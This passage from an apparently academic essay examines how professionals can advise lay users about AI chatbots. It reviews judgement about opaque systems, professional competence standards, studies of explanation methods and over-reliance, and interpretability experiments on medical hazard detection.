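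| Doctors (US medical boards) | Enough to give a medical reason for following or rejecting a recommendation | Each recommendation, using their own judgement | That they use AI in care | Covers mainly the doctor's use |
| Teachers in England (education department) | Common faults, such as inaccuracy and bias | Content of the final document | Use of pupils' personal data | Pupils need supervision and tools with safety features |

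The teachers' guidance relies on adult supervision of pupils and on tools that filter and monitor what they do. A school can arrange this in a classroom, but a teacher can't arrange it for a pupil doing homework at home, and neither can a doctor for a patient at home.

### Judgement about systems that nobody can see into

Wood and Rebera defend relying on judgement on philosophical grounds. Their main examples are military, though they think the argument extends to medicine and other fields with some changes. The argument starts from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. Rules have exceptions, and recognising one takes more than applying another rule. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a legitimate target but miss that he is bathing, which many people would see as a reason to hold fire. Similarly,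 a chatbot might correctly tell a tenant that she may withhold rent, while her lawyer knows that she'll need a reference from the same landlord next month.

Wood and Rebera then apply this kind of judgement to the AI system itself. People can get to know a system as they would a new colleague, and learn to recognise when it is close to the limit of what it can do, without seeing its mechanism. But Wood and Rebera argue that someone who doesn't know what mistakes an opaque system might make, or how serious they could be, ought not to use it, and that someone who knows a little should restrict its use, for instance to certain places and times. By this standard, an accountant who has never tried a tax chatbot shouldn't recommend it, and one who has tried it on simple returns should recommend it for simple returns at most.

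Their default is to avoid opaque systems unless these clearly improve results or save effort. They also treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. A commander who can handle the present threat, but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front, may hand some tasks to an opaque system once she has ruled out simpler systems and other people. If judgement were measured on a meter running from 100 down to 0, they think anyone who delegated to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0. A higher reading would mean she delegated too early.

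Taken literally, that is an odd target, because a doctor who has used up her judgement by the end of her shift has none left for an emergency. It also fits chatbot users badly. Miller asked Claude about her blood results to understand them, not because she was running out of judgement.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares a user getting to know a system to a dog handler. A handler can't say what goes on in the dog's brain, but she has a feel for when the dog is about to misbehave. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. People also trust each other despite being opaque to one another.

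Such familiarity takes a lot of work. Wood wants military handlers to be present while developers train a system, so that they learn what data it is trained on and what mistakes it makes. Handlers should also try to trick or "break" the system, and after a mission they should help the technicians find out what went wrong. Someone who simply buys a trained dog can't expect it to obey, and Wood thinks the same is true of someone who simply buys an AI system.

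Wood accepts that the comparison between dogs and AI systems has limits. One fault in a networked AI system can spread to many machines at once, whereas a dog's mistake usually doesn't spread to other dogs. Handlers also have to look for different warning signs, because AI systems err for reasons such as bad training data rather than fear or excitement. People can also get too attached to machines, and Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. His most important concession, made in a footnote, is that trust born of familiarity may not lead directly to accurate predictions, and that some technical knowledge is also needed. For example, a patient who has chatted happily with ChatGPT for a year may trust it more without being any better at spotting its errors.

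Wood writes mainly for professionals who use the systems themselves. When a doctor advises a patient, the patient is the handler, if anyone is. The doctor is more like a vet advising a family about getting a certain breed of dog. The vet knows the breed and something about the household, but won't be there when the family walks the dog. In Wood and Rebera's military example, a superior can take a system away from a subordinate who lacks the judgement to use it, but a doctor has no such power over a patient.

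Wood thinks simple guidelines are enough for tools whose mistakes do little harm, but that in medicine or war no list of dos and don'ts can replace familiarity with the tool. Yet a doctor at the end of an appointment has time to give the patient little more than a list. And if good judgement can't be written down as rules, as Wood and Rebera maintain, she can't give the patient hers in writing. She can still use it to decide which few instructions the patient needs, and whether to advise against using the tool at all.

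### Whether "reasonable understanding" can be tested

Critics can fairly complain that the professional standards are vague and that bar associations describe the required knowledge differently. The Oregon State Bar asks lawyers to understand "in sufficient detail" how a technology works. The Alaska Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & The Practice of Law* (2025) asks them to understand "to a reasonable degree" how it works, along with its limitations and its ability to protect secrets. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2025) asks lawyers to understand tools made for legal work well enough to use them in line with their professional duties, which is nearly circular because it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

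Oregon's wording presumably requires only a general account of how language models produce text, though taken literally it could require an account of the mechanism that nobody has. But a lawyer who has attended a one-hour seminar could claim to meet all of these standards, and a disciplinary committee would have trouble showing she was wrong.

When courts punish lawyers over AI, it is usually for something easier to prove than a poor understanding of the tool. In 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal and imposed more than $17,000 in sanctions because an attorney's brief relied on legal authority that did not exist. Anyone can establish that a case is invented without examining what the attorney understood about chatbots.

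Defenders of the standard can point out that the law uses the word "reasonable" widely, including in negligence, and that courts gradually give it content. A detailed list of what to know about a particular chatbot would also be out of date within months, and the ABA's opinion said it expected to update its guidance as the tools developed. Alabama's version is fairly easy to turn into questions for a lawyer, such as which task the tool does well, which it does badly, and what a wrong answer looks like. Wood and Rebera would add that some vagueness is unavoidable, because judgement can't be fully codified. They still want rules as a check on judgement, so that someone whose intuition departs sharply from a rule has a reason to think again.

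These replies work well enough for a lawyer's own filings, because judges see those filings and their decisions accumulate. They are less convincing for advice. Few people are likely to sue over a doctor's passing remark that a chatbot is fine for lab results, so courts will rarely get to decide what the doctor should have known.

### Whether advisers get enough feedback

A dog handler improves by seeing the dog misbehave, but an adviser mostly doesn't find out what happened after she gave her advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer recommends a chatbot to 100 tenants for writing to their landlords, and ten of the letters contain a serious legal mistake. Landlords challenge three of the ten, and two of those tenants come back to her. She may conclude that the chatbot is about 98% reliable, when the true figure is 90%. A colleague who only meets tenants once they are in court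 may underestimate its reliability, because she sees hardly any of the letters that worked.

Even professionals who see every output can miss mistakes. Mondaq cites a Stanford University study, published in March 2025, that manually reviewed answers from leading legal research tools. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters "hallucinated", giving false or unsupported answers, between 17% and 33% of the time. Companies have changed their products since, so the figures are a poor guide to today's error rates. Some answers cited a real case for a point it never discusses, or presented an argument the court had rejected as if it were the court's decision. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists will count such an answer as a success. Yet the ABA suggests that good prior experience with tools built for legal work, as these were, may justify less checking.

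Experts can get more feedback from their clients. The Ohio firm that asks new clients about AI learns what chatbots have been telling them. In Ontario, the employment lawyer Samanth Kompa has had frank conversations with clients who, after using AI, wanted to bring legally invalid claims against managers or co-workers. Knowing that this happens is useful for anyone who advises employees, although people whose chatbot correctly told them they had no claim may never have called her.

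An adviser can also try to make the tool fail, as Wood asks handlers to do, on a small scale. An accountant could take 30 questions that clients asked last year and whose answers she has since confirmed, remove identifying details, and type the questions into the version of the chatbot that clients use. She should keep the clients' own wording and leave out any facts they forgot to mention. In an afternoon she would see more of the chatbot's mistakes than clients would report in years.

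Thirty questions are too few to rule out uncommon but serious mistakes. A chatbot that gets one question in ten wrong would answer all 30 correctly about 4% of the time (0.9^30), and one that gets one in a hundred wrong would do so about 74% of the time (0.99^30). An accountancy body that pooled such tests from several hundred members could find errors that most members would never find on their own. Both the ABA's opinion and the accountants' code already allow a professional to rely on other people's expertise in this way.

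## Whether explanations of an output help people catch its errors

An accountant who has tried a tax chatbot on 30 old questions knows roughly how often it makes mistakes, but she can't know whether the answer her client is reading is wrong. If that answer came with an explanation, the client might be able to tell. Some philosophers therefore think explanations are worth having even if they only approximate what the model did. Hatherley and colleagues defend this view for medicine in their 2025 article on post hoc explanations, arguing that approximate explanations can improve people's functional understanding of an opaque system, make doctors who work with it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions.

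Functional understanding is the ability to predict how a system's output will change when its input changes, without knowing the mechanism. A doctor has some functional understanding of a program that estimates stroke risk if she knows that its estimate rises sharply with higher blood pressure but barely changes with height. Hatherley and colleagues think this helps her decide how much weight to give the estimate and explain to the patient why she did or didn't follow it.

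### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

A saliency map explains an output by colouring the pixels of an image that influenced it most. The software typically finds these by working out how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A radiologist might see a chest X-ray with a red patch over part of one lung. The patch shows her which pixels influenced the output but not how, which is one of Rudin's complaints about the method. If the patch covers a lesion, she still doesn't know whether the network responded to the lesion's shape, its brightness or something next to it.

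LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) can be used to explain the output of any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. Suppose a program rates a student's essay as probably written by AI. LIME makes many copies of the essay with different words deleted, runs the program on each copy and records the scores. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. If they are "moreover" and "furthermore", a teacher who taught the class to use those words last month has a good reason to doubt the rating. The weights only hold for texts very similar to this one, so she can't use them to judge the next student's essay.

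SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the features of a case, using a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group has won together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program predicts a 10% risk of a heart attack for a man who neither smokes nor has high blood pressure. It predicts 20% if he only smokes, 30% if he only has high blood pressure, and 60% if both are true. A man with both is 50 points above the starting figure, and SHAP has to divide those 50 points between smoking and blood pressure. (Real software usually starts from an average prediction, but the method is the same.)

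SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages each feature's effect on the prediction. If smoking comes first, it raises the prediction from 10% to 20%, and blood pressure then raises it to 60%. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 20 points, and smoking then adds 30. Smoking therefore gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points, and blood pressure gets (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points.

If the patient stopped smoking, the prediction would fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, but a doctor who sees these shares might expect it to fall by 20. For a man with normal blood pressure, smoking adds only 10 points. The effect of each feature depends on the other, and the shares don't show this. A different program that predicted 10%, 30%, 40% and 60% for the same four men would produce exactly the same shares for the man with both features, although in that program smoking always adds 20 points. The doctor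 can't tell from the explanation which program she is using, so it has not given her the functional understanding that Hatherley and colleagues hope for.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of methods that score one factor at a time, and uses a relative of SHAP that also scores pairs. In the heart attack example, this method could list 10 points for smoking alone, 20 for blood pressure alone and 20 more for the combination. This is more informative, but a program with 20 features has 190 pairs, and a busy doctor won't read them all.

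### The charge of "ersatz understanding"

The best-known criticism of these methods is *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), by Babic, Gerke and colleagues. They point out that developers fit the explaining algorithm to the opaque model's predictions, not to the original medical data, so the reasons it produces may have no causal connection to the prediction. A doctor who reads these reasons is likely to feel that she understands how the model works when she doesn't, which they call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels of an image may produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to justify the difference.

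Some of the findings Hatherley and colleagues collect from critics are quite damaging. In one study, explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models, whose outputs were therefore meaningless. In another, users reported similar levels of trust whether or not the explanation contained any information.

In reply, Hatherley and colleagues cite the philosopher Andrés Páez's point that scientists learn a great deal from models and idealisations that are literally false. They also cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's outputs would change with its inputs. They add that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, yet people rely on those experts anyway.

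The comparison with people has a limit, which Hatherley and colleagues mention in a footnote. Suppose a manager rejects an upgrade to the company's computers and cites the budget, when his real worry is how the upgrade would affect his own job. The budget may be a good reason to reject it, but an employee who believes him will wrongly expect him to agree once there is money. An explanation of this sort can justify one decision and still mislead anyone who uses it to predict the next.

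Babic and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether people understand the inner workings, while Hatherley and colleagues care more about whether people can predict outputs and make better decisions. An explanation could fail to convey the inner workings and still help people predict outputs and make better decisions. Researchers have to test whether it does help, because this can't be inferred from the fact that people also tolerate misleading explanations from each other.

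The most useful part of the defence for an adviser may be Hatherley and colleagues' suggestion to combine post hoc explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations". These cover why anyone should trust the company and its engineers, what they did to avoid bias, and how they worked with the people who will use the system. If a student asks about an essay-feedback tool, the teacher can look into all of this before the student uses it, but the findings won't show which of the tool's comments are wrong.

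Babic and colleagues instead suggest letting people change the inputs and see how the output changes. Their example is a computer decision aid that a doctor and prospective parents can use together when a baby may be born at the limit of viability. A patient can try something similar with a chatbot by asking about her blood results again with a different age. But because a chatbot's replies vary at random, she would first have to ask the identical question several times to see how much the replies differ.

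### Experiments with professionals

A University of Michigan team led by the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. According to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also got heatmaps (saliency maps laid over the X-rays). In three of the six cases, the predictions came from a model the team had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

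On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them, though the margins of error around the two gains overlap heavily. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with heatmaps doing anything from lowering accuracy by about 3 points to raising it by about 7. Heatmaps therefore probably didn't undo all of the damage from the biased model, but they may have reduced it.

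Some of the heatmaps plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the colour was on the bones, guess that the model was using bone density as a clue to age, and conclude that its pneumonia prediction was unreliable. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. These clinicians knew a lot about pneumonia, but reading the heatmap correctly also required some knowledge of how image models go wrong.

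*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results from two experiments. Both compared people who saw an AI score with people who saw the same score and a heatmap. In one, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects, at about ten seconds per image. The AI on its own caught 92.9% of the defects. Workers with heatmaps performed 7.7 percentage points better than workers with the score alone.

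In the other experiment, radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. This AI was weaker and caught only five of the seven (71.4%), so the radiologists had errors to correct. Those who saw heatmaps performed 4.7 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Hatherley and colleagues emphasize this result because Senoner and colleagues report that experts with heatmaps were more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

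The two teams used similar pictures for different purposes. In the factory, the heatmap marked places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one, so a worker could look there and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist could likewise look at the marked patch and decide whether it contained a lesion. Neither had to know anything about the model. Jabbour's clinicians had to work out from the coloured patch what was wrong with the model's reasoning, which is much harder.

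Reviews of the wider literature are also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. But 22 also showed that the format matters, and that some styles increased mental effort or led users to infer more certainty than was warranted. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Methods such as heatmaps improved clinicians' opinions of the system more often than their decisions. In several studies, explanations that showed similar past cases or used medical concepts did better on both. Only 12 of the 51 papers appeared in journals aimed mainly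 at practising clinicians, so an adviser may well never see this evidence.

A study can find that explanations help people without showing that they help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice, so an explanation that just persuaded people to agree would also appear to help. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, also reported a benefit from correct advice. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, included wrong advice. They gave 22 general practitioners explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although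 the doctors trusted highlighted text most. Every doctor received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having one helped.

### What happens when the explanation is wrong

He et al. gave clinicians explanations that the researchers knew to be false. Their AI recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units without help to 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the explanation added. The second drop, which isolates the explanation's effect, was not statistically significant. Less experienced clinicians gained the most. Average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

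For ten further cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation, giving each factor another factor's weight. Specialists confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense, but nobody warned the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations, scored by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed. The less experienced clinicians did worst. They had gained most from good explanations, seemingly in part by believing them without checking.

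The study had only eight clinicians and ten cases, so its result is only suggestive. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias. The clinicians also did the rounds in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The way He and colleagues built their good explanations raises a separate worry. The first version often conflicted with medical knowledge, so they added constraints to the explaining algorithm until a panel of doctors was satisfied. For example, one patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had then risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. A doctor would expect it to raise the dose, and after the researchers added a constraint, the explanation showed it doing so. But the constraint changed only the explanation, not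 the dosing model. If the model really had treated the combination as a reason to give less insulin, the corrected explanation would hide the fault from the doctors who could have spotted it, which is the kind of problem Babic and colleagues were worried about.

### Experiments with chatbots and lay users

A language model can produce explanations of its answers without any extra software. If a patient asks a chatbot why her anion gap is low, the reply will contain an answer and several supporting sentences, which may not describe how the model reached that answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, took the supporting text as a fairly faithful account of how the system had reached its answer.

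They then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant used a fictional AI called Theta to help answer eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, so that half of the answers were wrong. Some replies also included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

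The table shows how often people's final answer agreed with Theta's. The last two columns combine these figures to show how often people would be right overall if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People right overall, Theta right 50% | People right overall, Theta right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
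| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. (When answers came with neither, people agreed more with wrong ones than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.) The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, which they may not. If they did, an explanation would make them right more often overall but worse at catching the remaining errors. This would be a reasonable trade for trivia questions, but a patient may care more about one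 serious mistake than about nine correct answers.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta's answer was right and came without sources, 71.4% of people wanted to ask one if they saw the answer alone, compared with 28.2% if they also saw an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were similar.

Some explanations contained inconsistencies that could reveal the error. In its wrong answer about Brazil, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with an inconsistency like this, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency, and the researchers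 hadn't planted them, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

People get the full benefit of sources only if they open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, which could explain the difference. The links in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which a patient can't count on with every chatbot.

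Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked which type of explanation does the most harm when people cannot verify an answer. They showed high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, one of which saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

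Showing people arguments for and against an answer is a promising way to help them catch errors, but it needs a larger test. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support a milder conclusion. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with no explanation, 58.0% with a one-sided argument, 54.0% with the chain of thought and 46.9% with arguments on both sides. The chain of thought barely changed acceptance of wrong answers, and it raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%. People who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly overall, the same as those who saw both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted with arguments on both sides could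 easily be chance.

Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. A chain of thought may or may not match the AI's underlying computation, but the one-sided argument can't be a record of that computation, because a different model wrote the argument after the answer already existed.

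### Whether the user can check the explanation

These experiments suggest that an explanation helps people catch errors when it contains something they can check against their own knowledge. A factory worker can see whether a component is missing, and a person who can divide 213 by 430 can see that Theta has contradicted itself. A link lets people look up what they don't know. But when a paragraph about an unfamiliar subject is internally consistent, a lay reader has nothing to check and may have only its fluency to judge it by.

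To help experts catch an error, an explanation has to contain a claim they can settle with their expertise. Jabbour's clinicians showed that knowing the subject isn't enough. A radiologist can settle the claim "There is a lesion here", but a coloured patch on a bone gives her no such claim unless she also knows what it implies about the model.

Some of the evidence fits less well. Palod and colleagues sorted judgements by how well people thought they could solve the problem. Those who said they already knew the answer were right 80.0% of the time without any explanation, and no type of explanation improved on this. Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 58.9% with the chain of thought. People with less knowledge therefore seem to have gained more. They had all studied some science at school, so they may have been able to follow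 individual steps of a solution they could not have found themselves. These subgroups were small and people assessed their own ability, so the figures are weak evidence either way. A study by He and colleagues suggests a similar middle group, between senior clinicians, who gained little because they could already set the dose, and junior ones, who gained from good explanations but were badly placed to reject bad ones.

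The studies also differ in how often the AI was wrong, whether its errors were natural or planted, and what the explanation looked like. Any of these could explain part of the difference in results.

If the pattern is real, the patient with the blood results is in a worse position than almost everyone in the experiments with professionals. If the chatbot explained that the "carbon dioxide" on her report is the gas she breathes out, and reassured her on that basis, her doctor would see the mistake at once, because the test mostly measures bicarbonate. The patient probably couldn't tell that explanation from a correct one, and if she asked for more detail, she would get more text of the same kind. Hatherley and colleagues mention that developers can reduce over-reliance by making users commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. That may work for a doctor choosing a dose of insulin,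 but the patient has no judgement of her own to commit to.

She can still compare the numbers in the reply with those on her report, look for contradictions, and open the sources. A tenant can likewise look up a statute that a chatbot cites, though he may not know whether a court has read it narrowly or whether it covers his type of lease.

An adviser can tell people that a convincing explanation is not evidence that an answer is right, and that a source they have read is much better evidence. She could also suggest asking the chatbot for the strongest case against its answer, as long as she makes clear that there is little evidence that this helps.

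### A trial that would settle the matter

Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to rely more on clinical trials than on explanations. Researchers could apply the same principle to test explanations for lay people. They would recruit patients awaiting blood results and give them realistic results to interpret with a chatbot's help. They would randomly assign each patient to see the chatbot's answer alone, with an explanation, with sources, or with arguments for and against it. Some answers would contain mistakes the chatbot had actually made, which the researchers would correct before any patient left.

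The trial would also have to vary what people know. Comparing doctors with patients isn't enough, because they differ in too many other ways. A random half of each group could first have a ten-minute lesson on the test, and the other half a lesson on something unrelated. If explanations help people catch errors only when they can check the explanations, patients who had the unrelated lesson should benefit little from them, and those who have just learned what the test measures should benefit clearly more.

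The researchers should report separately how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, since a single accuracy figure can hide over-reliance. They would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 70%, if each person judged one wrong answer. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group, who each judged four wrong answers. Testing whether the lesson changes the effect of the explanation would take considerably more people.

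People who judge answers correctly are not necessarily better off. Strong and colleagues found that few healthcare studies follow people after the decision to see whether their treatment changed or they came to less harm. In a second stage, patients could use the different versions with their own results, under a doctor's supervision. Researchers could record whether patients called the practice when a result needed attention and how often they sought care when nothing was wrong.

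## What interpretability research can tell an adviser

The explanations in those experiments mostly came from a separate program or were more text from the chatbot. Interpretability researchers instead study a model's internal states, the numbers it computes between question and answer, to find out what they represent and how they cause the output. If this works, a company could one day give an accurate account of how its chatbot reached an answer, and a doctor could reasonably ask for one before recommending the chatbot. If it doesn't, advisers who insist on such an account would have to reject nearly every AI tool that patients, clients and students use now.

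Patil, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, argue that medicine needs to understand how language models work internally before their use in clinical practice can be legitimate. London would accept good trials instead. So far, researchers can read some of what goes on inside a model, but they are much worse at using it to correct wrong answers.

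### Reading the numbers inside a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba that anyone can download, the list has 3,584 entries and 28 layers update it. Processing a 100-token message therefore produces about ten million numbers (100 × 28 × 3,584) before the model writes a word.

The easiest way to search the numbers inside a model is with a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether they contain information about medical emergencies. She collects a few hundred messages that doctors have labelled "emergency" or "routine", runs the model on each, and saves the list of numbers from one layer. She fits a weighted sum to most of the lists so that emergencies get high scores, then tests it on the rest. If it scores those correctly too, the numbers contain the information, but the model may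 not use it.

Unlike a probe, which only looks for the concept the researcher chose, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody specified. A single number in the list rarely stands for a single concept, because the network stores many concepts as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a much longer one, perhaps with 16,384 entries, and is trained to rebuild the original from it. Its training penalises it for using many entries at once, so it describes each state with relatively few. Researchers call these entries features, and they name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. If those texts are all about chest pain, they label it "chest pain". The label is a guess until they test it by turning the feature up or down while the model runs. If the answer changes as they predicted, the feature helps to cause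 it.

A circuit trace follows a single answer back through the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Software diagrams the intermediate steps by linking the features active in early layers to those in later layers and finally to the output, and estimates how much each contributed. The software uses an approximate copy of the model, so researchers check the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. A trace that passes this check is the closest available thing to an account of the mechanism, but it covers only one answer to one prompt. If a patient words her question differently, the model may reach its answer through different steps.

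### A test on 400 medical cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods can correct a model's medical mistakes. The models had to classify each of 400 short cases as needing action or not. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, 132 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of those described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

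The team then trained probes on Qwen's internal states. The best one separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. It doesn't measure how many hazards the probe would catch, because that depends on how high a score must be to trigger an alarm.

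Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% from the 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output. The subtraction makes little sense because the two figures measure different things. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while the model's own answers were correct in 70%, which is still a large difference.

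Two findings also cast doubt on whether the model "knew" about the hazards it missed. A probe reached an AUROC of 96% even at the first layer, before the model has done much processing, so the wording alone may be enough to tell most hazardous cases from harmless ones. The physician also wrote 92% of the hazardous cases but only 27% of the harmless ones, and a probe that detected only whether the physician wrote a case would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

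The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the internal states to make the models catch more hazards. For Steerling-8B, the other model they tested, the table covers only the cases the physician wrote.

| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
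| Qwen: 20 features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: whole state at layer 22, strong shift | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: whole state at layer 23, strong shift | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling, presents it as an inherently interpretable language model, which sounds like what Rudin asks for. Its calculation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that people can read and reset. Yet resetting the relevant concepts did no better than resetting random ones. Nearly all the concept values were close to zero, and most of the model's computation seems to have bypassed the concept layer. Someone who read that layer would have learned little about why the model missed a hazard.

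The sparse autoencoder changed none of the model's answers, right or wrong. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers cancelled its effect, but the autoencoder may just have been poor. They trained it on only the text of these 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. By comparison, Anthropic's researchers have extracted millions of features from their model Claude 3 Sonnet.

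A simpler method produced the best results. The researchers averaged Qwen's internal states for the hazards it had caught and for those it had missed, took the difference, and added a large multiple of that difference to the model's internal state as it wrote its answer. Qwen then caught 19 hazards it had previously missed, but it missed four it had previously caught and still missed 60 others. This result may overstate the benefit, because the researchers seem to have calculated the difference from the same cases they tested it on. At a lower strength, shifting the state in a random direction worked about as well.

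The researchers counted errors with software that searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", and it overlooked advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had flagged about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Some of the "corrections" may therefore have been changes of wording. Both models are also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the same percentages may not apply there.

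The study's results are more encouraging for detecting errors than for correcting them. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that passes doubtful cases to a person. Of the real messages, 6% described a hazard. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. Out of 1,000 messages, it would flag 57 hazards and 47 harmless ones. A nurse could sort these out, but a patient at home would have to work out alone which warnings were false. Predicting which hazards the model would miss was harder than detecting hazards, with an AUROC of 81%.

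### What practitioners might do with it

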